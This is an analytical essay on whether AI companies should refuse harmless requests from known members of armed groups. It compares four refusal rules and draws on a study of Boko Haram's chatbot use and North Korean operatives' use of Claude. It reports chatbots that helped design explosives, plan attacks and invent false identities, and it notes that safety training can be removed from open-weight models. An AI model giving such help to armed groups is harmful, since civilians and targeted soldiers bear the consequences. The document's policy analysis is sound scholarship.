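The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official proof of identity. Anthropic does not accept expired documents, photocopies or temporary paper IDs, which may be all that a refugee has. Requiring identification from everyone would therefore shut out many people who had fled from armed groups but admit a cartel accountant with a valid driving licence.

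Companies can avoid much of this harm by asking for identity documents only from people who want the riskiest functions. Anthropic and OpenAI both let people who fail verification for their cybersecurity programmes keep using ordinary models. Someone without a passport may then be unable to use Claude to test a bank's defences but can still use it to translate a letter.

### Models without accounts

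Identity checks don't apply to models that people run themselves. Developers of open-weight models publish the files needed to run them, so anyone can download a model and use it on their own computer without opening an account. They can also remove its safety training.

Supporters of screening reply that the best closed models are still more capable, and that cloud companies could check the customers who rent computers to run large open-weight models. These replies are somewhat persuasive for hacking and biology, where a better model may let someone do what he otherwise couldn't, but very little for benign assistance. A model small enough to run on a laptop can explain how to clean a spark plug or translate a letter about a boiler, so a Hezbollah member who loses his account may only need to download such a model.

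## Should an AI model refuse a harmless request from a known member?

A company seems to achieve very little by refusing to tell a Hezbollah member how to clean a spark plug if he can learn it from a model on his own laptop. But an armed group needs many small answers, and getting good ones within seconds might make it noticeably stronger. Until 2026, outsiders had very little evidence of what such groups were asking AI models.

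### What Boko Haram asked chatbots

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, published a study of how the Nigerian jihadist movement Boko Haram uses AI. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. The interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, ADF Magazine reports, and came from both factions, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and its rival, JAS.

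The former members said they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. They used the chatbots to plan attacks and design explosives, but also to ask about logistics and maintaining captured equipment, and to work out why a mission had failed. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that the former members saw AI as a "general-purpose technology" for whatever questions came up. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* points out that requests for advice on vehicle repair or logistics wouldn't conflict with the models' safeguards.

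In the best-known example, the Nigerian army dug trenches around its bases that ISWAP's fighters could not cross on their motorcycles. One former member told Juelich that they had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and used AI to learn how. "[T]he next time we attacked, we could jump," he said, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Dexter Ingram, a former State Department official, writes in *The handler was the app* that a commander told the chatbot which motorcycles they had and how far they needed to jump. The fighters still had to practise, and eighteen died in training while eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

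The eNCA article, by the news agency AFP, calls a request like this "not necessarily nefarious". Juelich seems to agree, since she told AFP that explosives "don't fall into that category". If the former member's story is accurate, a fairly ordinary answer about motorcycles helped a designated organisation attack an army base. But the idea came from the film, and the number of deaths suggests that the riders still had to do most of the work themselves.

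Juelich's evidence has several limits. She relied on former members' memories, and they may have exaggerated or confused the chatbots' advice with that of the foreign jihadists who trained them. Ingram calls the evidence "field testimony, not server logs". Most of the use the members described took place by the end of 2024, on models that companies have since replaced. A Google spokesman told The New York Times that the company's experts had reviewed the research and found the responses too vague to result in misuse (*How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*).

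The study also did not measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities. In the podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026), Juelich explained that a group may grow stronger for many reasons at once, which makes it hard to attribute the improvement to AI. Tricia Bacon, a terrorism scholar on the same podcast, guessed that AI improves parts of some organisations' work by 5% or 10%, and perhaps 20%. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

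Even a 5% improvement in an insurgency's effectiveness would be worth preventing. But nobody knows how much of any improvement comes from harmless answers and how much from answers about explosives, which the models were already supposed to withhold. To find out, researchers would need a group's real requests, which only the AI companies have. They would then have to sort the requests by type and trace what the group did with the answers.

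Juelich's finding about who used the chatbots matters more for a rule about members. Each faction had a team of five to 20 people who put questions to the models and passed on the answers, according to ASIS International. Ordinary fighters generally could not use chatbots themselves. A question from a Boko Haram camp was therefore probably asked on the group's behalf, even if it was about an engine. A member asking about his own boiler is easier to imagine in Hezbollah or a drug cartel, where many members live at home and own a phone.

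### Office work for North Korea

In the North Korean case, most of the help the users wanted was harmless. Anthropic (2025) found that North Korean operatives were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies. Claude helped them invent false identities, pass coding tests, and then do the technical work their employers had hired them to do. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* (2025) describes North Korean remote workers who have used AI since 2024 to steal data and earn revenue for their government.

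Inventing an identity for a job application is fraud, but models routinely help honest programmers fix bugs for their employers. Such help still benefited the North Korean government here, because the purpose of the scheme was to earn the programmer's wages. The work brings in money directly, so that link doesn't depend on a fungibility argument, though connecting the money to weapons takes a further step.

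But the case is a weak argument for refusing *known* members. The operatives hid who they were, so a rule that applied only to known North Koreans would have had no effect until Anthropic identified them, at which point it banned their accounts. US sanctions would have required it to stop serving people in North Korea anyway, even if their code was harmless.

### Four rules

Suppose a company has good evidence that a user belongs to Boko Haram. It could train its model to follow any of four rules.

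The simplest policy is to **refuse the person**. The main argument is that a model can't judge how harmless a request is from the request alone. A question about jumping a gap on a motorcycle looks like a question about sport, even if it is for an attack. Attacks require fuel, food and repairs as well as weapons, and a model that sees one message at a time can't tell which repair is for the attack. People may die if it wrongly helps, whereas a wrong refusal means that a member of a violent group has to look up the answer elsewhere. If he joined freely, he can also end the refusals by leaving the group.

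A company could instead have the model **judge the request** and ignore the user's membership. The model would still refuse to give dangerous information or to help anyone who announced a plan to hurt people. Otherwise it would work like a public library, which lends a repair manual to anyone with a card. Supporters argue that the danger comes from what an answer enables people to do, and that an explanation of spark plugs enables almost nothing new. The company also wouldn't have to decide who is a terrorist, which it would often get wrong.

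Under a rule to **refuse the group's work**, the model would help a member with his private life but stop once the conversation showed that the help was for his organisation. It would explain how to fix the heater in his house, but not how to keep the group's six trucks running. This rule gives more weight to the purpose of the help than to who is asking or the subject. It resembles the distinction *Dhirane* suggests between a member and his organisation, and the one German judges drew for a mother who sent money to her daughter in ISIS. The model would act only on what the user had already revealed, so it would not have to interrogate anyone.

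The last rule is to **help only with basic needs**. The model would refuse a member by default but make exceptions for food, medical care, safety and leaving the group. One reason is that people who join an armed group still have some claims on others, which is why humanitarian law requires doctors to treat wounded insurgents. A more practical reason to help members leave is that Boko Haram is weaker when they go home, so even someone who cared only about defeating it should want a model to help them.

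### Six requests

To compare the rules, suppose the Boko Haram member makes six requests, none of which calls for dangerous information. He wants to:

- repair the motorcycle that his wife rides to market
- learn how to jump a four-metre gap on a motorcycle
- plan deliveries of flour to a village that the group controls
- work out how much food and fuel a camp of 60 fighters needs each month
- translate a letter to his mother
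- translate a communiqué in which the group offers to negotiate with the government

| Request | Refuse the person | Judge the request | Refuse the group's work | Help only with basic needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family motorcycle | Refuse | Help | Help | Refuse, unless someone needs it to reach a hospital |
| Trench jump | Refuse | Help, unless he mentions the attack | Refuse if he mentions the base or his unit; otherwise help | Refuse |
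| Flour for the village | Refuse | Help | Refuse if the group runs the deliveries | Help |
| Supplies for the camp | Refuse | Help, unless he mentions an attack | Refuse | Refuse, except for medical care |
| Letter home | Refuse | Help | Help | Refuse, unless it concerns illness, danger or leaving |
| Communiqué | Refuse | Help, unless it contains threats | Refuse | Refuse |

The trench jump is a hard case for all four rules. If Ingram is right about what the commander typed, the message could have left out the army base. A model told to refuse the group's work would then have had only a motorcycle and a distance to go on. Refusing the person, or helping only with basic needs, would have blocked the request only if the user had been identified. A commander who had been through the group's AI training was unlikely to say who he was, so in practice the company would have needed some other way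 to identify the account.

The case of the camp supplies is the strongest objection to judging only the request. The user has told the model that the food and fuel are for 60 fighters, and a model following this rule would help keep them in the field because the arithmetic is harmless. A supporter of the rule could reply that the arithmetic is easy and the fighters will eat anyway. But the model would also help if the camp grew to 200 fighters the next month, and it would go on to suggest cheaper suppliers and better routes.

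The rule about basic needs oddly allows help with the flour, which fighters could steal or tax, but not with the letter, which could hardly hurt anyone. Its supporters can reply that refusing the flour would leave a village hungry, while refusing to translate the letter would only disappoint one man. That is a good reason to help with the flour, but it doesn't justify refusing the letter unless something else is wrong with helping him.

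### When is a helper complicit?

Helping a known member with a harmless request might be wrong as a form of complicity, which means sharing responsibility for what somebody else does. Two philosophical accounts of complicity lead to different views of these requests.

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), argues that people are accountable for wrongs they intentionally take part in, even if their own part makes no difference. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. More than a thousand bombers took part, so each crew could truthfully say that the city would have burned without them. Kutz thinks this does not excuse them, because each crew meant to take part in the raid.

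On this view, a company that explains spark plugs to everyone isn't complicit in Boko Haram's killings merely because one of the people asking is a member. The company isn't trying to contribute to anything the group does. An engineer who learns about the trench and then helps the riders reach the base has joined in the attack, even if the riders would have found another way across. Kutz's principle is less helpful with a merchant who supplies the camp only for the money. The merchant doesn't want the fighters to win, but it would be odd if his indifference cleared him, and Kutz treats people who merely facilitate a wrong as a harder case.

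Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), give more weight to what the help does. They judge a helper by how bad the main wrong is, how responsible he is for his own act, and how much the act contributes to the wrong. His responsibility depends on how freely he acted and what he knew. They multiply these three factors, then add to the result if he shares the wrongdoer's purpose. An act can count as a contribution even if it proves unnecessary, as long as it might have been essential.

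In an example with invented numbers, the badness of Boko Haram's attacks is 100 and the company does not share the group's aims.

| Request | Responsibility | Contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family motorcycle; the company knows he is a member | 0.8 | 0.0001 | 0.008 |
| Trench jump; the company knows what it is for | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 |
| Trench jump; the company sees only a motorcycle and a distance | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

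The group is equally bad in every row, but the company's share of the blame varies a thousandfold. Nobody could measure these quantities so precisely, but the example shows why a user's membership alone isn't enough to decide whether to refuse. Membership indicates how bad the wrong might be, but gives little evidence of whether a particular answer contributes to it.

Lepora and Goodin also think that an act can be right even if it makes a person complicit. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of the killers fled to refugee camps in what was then Zaire, took control of the camps and diverted aid. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières withdrew because it did not want to sustain the killers. Other agencies stayed because most people in the camps needed food and medicine. There were serious moral objections to both choices, as there would be to either answer to the request about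 flour.

Someone who favours refusing can argue that it doesn't matter whether the help contributes to any wrong, because decent people would not do even a harmless favour for a murderer or a member of Boko Haram. Lepora and Goodin would call this a concern about consorting with wrongdoers, which they distinguish from complicity because it need not contribute to a wrong. It is a respectable reason for a person to decline. It is less persuasive for a company with hundreds of millions of users, which doesn't choose them the way a person chooses friends. Being cut off by several such companies is more like losing telephone service than losing a friend.

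### Can he get the answer somewhere else?

A refusal prevents less harm if the user can easily get the answer elsewhere. Juelich's interviews suggest that Boko Haram fighters could already get advice elsewhere, but only slowly. When they captured unfamiliar equipment, they had to contact people in their network and wait for a reply. She explains on the podcast with Byman and colleagues that with a chatbot they could immediately find out how to maintain it.

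The group also paid for subscriptions and trained people to use them, according to HSToday, so it must have thought that chatbots were better than free web pages. But this is weak evidence about the value of harmless answers, because the same subscriptions also helped with explosives. A group might pay for the dangerous answers and ask about motorcycle repairs only because it already has the subscription.

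Members refused by one company can try another, and Juelich found that Boko Haram kept accounts with several. She therefore wants minimum safety standards for all providers. Such a standard is sensible for bomb-making, where every provider has good reason to refuse everyone. It would be much harder to justify for help with spark plugs, because all the providers would have to agree on who belongs to which group and then refuse those members advice that is printed in an owner's manual.

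Kutz would not excuse the company merely because another provider would have helped. If an employee knows that the jump is for an attack and lets the model go on advising, she takes part in the attack, whatever DeepSeek would have done. The existence of alternatives is therefore a good argument against refusing harmless requests in order to prevent harm, but it does not excuse knowingly taking part.

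### False claims and hidden membership

This section has so far assumed that the company knows the user is a member, but usually it has only his word. A claim of membership is more believable than a claim to be a researcher, because people rarely lie to get worse service. But a teenager might type "I'm in Boko Haram" on his brother's account to annoy him. If the model then refused all requests from that account, the brother would lose help with everything. If it refused only the group's work, he would probably notice no change, because he would have no reason to ask for help with tasks such as maintaining an insurgency's trucks.

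Lies are a bigger problem for the basic-needs rule because a user can get help by lying. A commander could falsely say that he wanted to leave, or that food for his camp was for a village. The best protection is to make exceptions only for answers that would do little damage if the story were false. Advice on bringing down a child's fever is safe to give even to a liar, but a detailed plan for moving twenty tonnes of flour is not, so the model could reasonably ask which relief agency was involved before providing the plan.

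An exception for safety needs similar limits. Some of Juelich's interviewees said AI had helped reduce casualties in their own ranks. One recalled learning that it sometimes made sense to send 20 fighters instead of 200, HSToday reports. This kept fighters alive, but it was also military advice. The exception should cover someone who is lost or bleeding, but not a commander who wants to lose fewer men in his next attack.

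Any penalty for admitting membership also encourages members to hide it. Suppose 100 members use a chatbot and 30 of them mention their group. If the model refuses everything those 30 ask for, most will start a new conversation and leave out their membership. The refusals will only have delayed their answers about boilers, and the company will have lost warnings that might have led it to look more closely at those accounts' other requests.

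Supporters of refusal can reply that every rule encourages people to hide something, and that nobody would abolish the checks banks make on customers because robbers lie to them. They can add that a member who asks about his unit's trucks without mentioning the unit must also leave out some of the details that would make the answer useful. This is a good defence of refusing to help with the group's work, but it does little to justify refusing a member's personal requests, because he can describe a noisy boiler without saying what he belongs to.

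If the company lets members speak freely, it will learn things that increase its legal risk. Once an employee has read that a repair is for Boko Haram's trucks, for example, the company can no longer claim it didn't know. A company that thinks only about that risk might therefore prefer members to keep quiet, even if investigators would not.

### Civilians under a group's rule

Refusal seems most reasonable when the person is a commander, but many people who live among an armed group are harder to classify. ISS Today's *Boko Haram's intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence* describes ISWAP members who live as farmers, traders or artisans and pass on what they hear from their neighbours. The group also gathers information through members' friends and relatives. A trader who asks for help repairing his motorcycle may need it for his stall, for spying or for both.

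This is an argument for caution about members, but a cautious rule could also do serious harm to everyone else. Such a trader's neighbours may not know that he is a member, and a model is even less likely to be able to tell him apart from them. Boko Haram has also abducted many people, most famously 276 schoolgirls from Chibok in 2014, and forced women to marry its fighters. If one of these women writes that she lives in a Boko Haram camp and her baby has a fever, a model that has learned to refuse members might refuse to help her.

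Aid workers in such places use these tools. *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict* (2026) draws on interviews with 15 volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, which are local aid groups. Some worked in areas controlled by different armed actors, and nine of the 15 had used generative AI in their aid work. A volunteer who asks for help with a food delivery may well have to mention the armed group whose checkpoint it must pass, which could make his request look like one from that group's welfare office.

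Defenders of refusal would answer that their rule covers only known members, not everyone who lives near them. A company could require strong evidence before applying the rule. But it would suffer almost none of the harm from refusing the wrong person, while one embarrassing case of helping a terrorist could end up in court or in the newspapers. Banks with similar incentives have turned away lawful charities, and there is little reason to expect AI companies to act differently.

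### Help with leaving

A model might be able to help members leave, but there is little evidence for this. Nigeria set up a programme in 2016 for former Boko Haram members whom military intelligence judged low-risk. RESOLVE Network (2022) interviewed 13 of them when more people were leaving the group than the authorities could absorb. bicc's *Maximising Impact of Defection Programming in the Lake Chad Basin* (2025) found that residents, traditional leaders and officials disagreed about how to treat those who returned. A member who asks how to leave therefore needs to know whom he can safely approach, and an outdated or overconfident answer could get him killed.

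The nearest test of a chatbot in this role involved former members rather than current ones. In 2025 the company Mythos Labs offered its chatbot, Aldous, to 52 former members of ISIS and two other groups in Indonesia and the Philippines. Champion's *Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention* (2026) reports that 61% showed lower risk after three months and none showed higher risk. But these are the company's own figures, from a small group over a short period. Champion warns that such results don't establish that the tool caused the change, and that some users may have given the answers they thought were expected.

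It will also be hard to show that such a chatbot prevents attacks, because people convicted of terrorism rarely commit another terrorist offence, so even a useless programme could look like a success. Champion cites a database of 629 people convicted in the United States, of whom 20 committed further offences, none of them terrorist. More encouragingly, 80% chose to talk to Aldous although they knew that officials would see their conversations. Former members will apparently discuss their lives with a chatbot, and some current members might too, if it did not end the conversation as soon as they said who they were.

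An exception for members who want help leaving the group would therefore have few downsides and might do some good. It would work better if the model also helped with ordinary requests, because a member is more likely to ask a chatbot about leaving if it has already helped him write to his mother.

### Illegal, optional or wrong

A harmless request from a known member raises three separate questions, which can have different answers: whether the law forbids answering the request, whether a company may refuse to answer it, and whether answering it would be wrong.

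The flour example shows how law and morality can conflict. If Boko Haram's welfare office asks for the delivery plan, preparing it is probably a crime under § 2339B. It might still be the right thing to do if the villagers had no other source of food and the fighters would take only a little. A company can't ask its model to break the law for that reason, but it can direct the user to a relief agency that has permission to deliver food, and it can press Congress for an exemption. It should not conclude that feeding the village would have been wrong merely because it was illegal.

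Material support law can also permit help that is wrong, such as help for a militia that no government has listed. Section 2339B does not forbid an American company to plan the militia's food and fuel supplies, and § 2339A applies only if the company knows or intends that its help will be used for one of the crimes that section lists. But if the militia regularly massacres civilians, helping to supply it is wrong for the same reasons as helping Boko Haram, and a model that checked only the official lists would miss this.

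If the member is not himself on a sanctions list and the letter to his mother is purely private, the company can probably translate it lawfully, and there is nothing wrong with doing so. The company may still refuse, because American businesses can generally choose their customers, though civil rights laws restrict discrimination on grounds such as race and religion. Refusing someone for belonging to Boko Haram is not discrimination on such a ground, but a company that refused Muslims from north-east Nigeria to avoid the group's members could violate those laws. A company might refuse the member because checking his letter costs more than he pays, or because it fears bad publicity. These business reasons don't make translating the letter a form of support for terrorism.

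Of the four rules, refusing the group's work fits the moral arguments best. It stops the model from knowingly supplying the camp, and it does not punish a family for a father's membership. As far as the law allows, the rule should make exceptions for civilians' food, medical care and help with leaving. If a user is personally on a sanctions list, the company will usually have to refuse to help him even with the letter.

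This rule would not have stopped the trench jump if the commander mentioned only his motorcycles and the distance. Refusing known members would have stopped it only if the company had already identified him. To prevent that kind of help, a company would have to find and close the accounts that Boko Haram's AI teams use, since those accounts exist to do the group's work.
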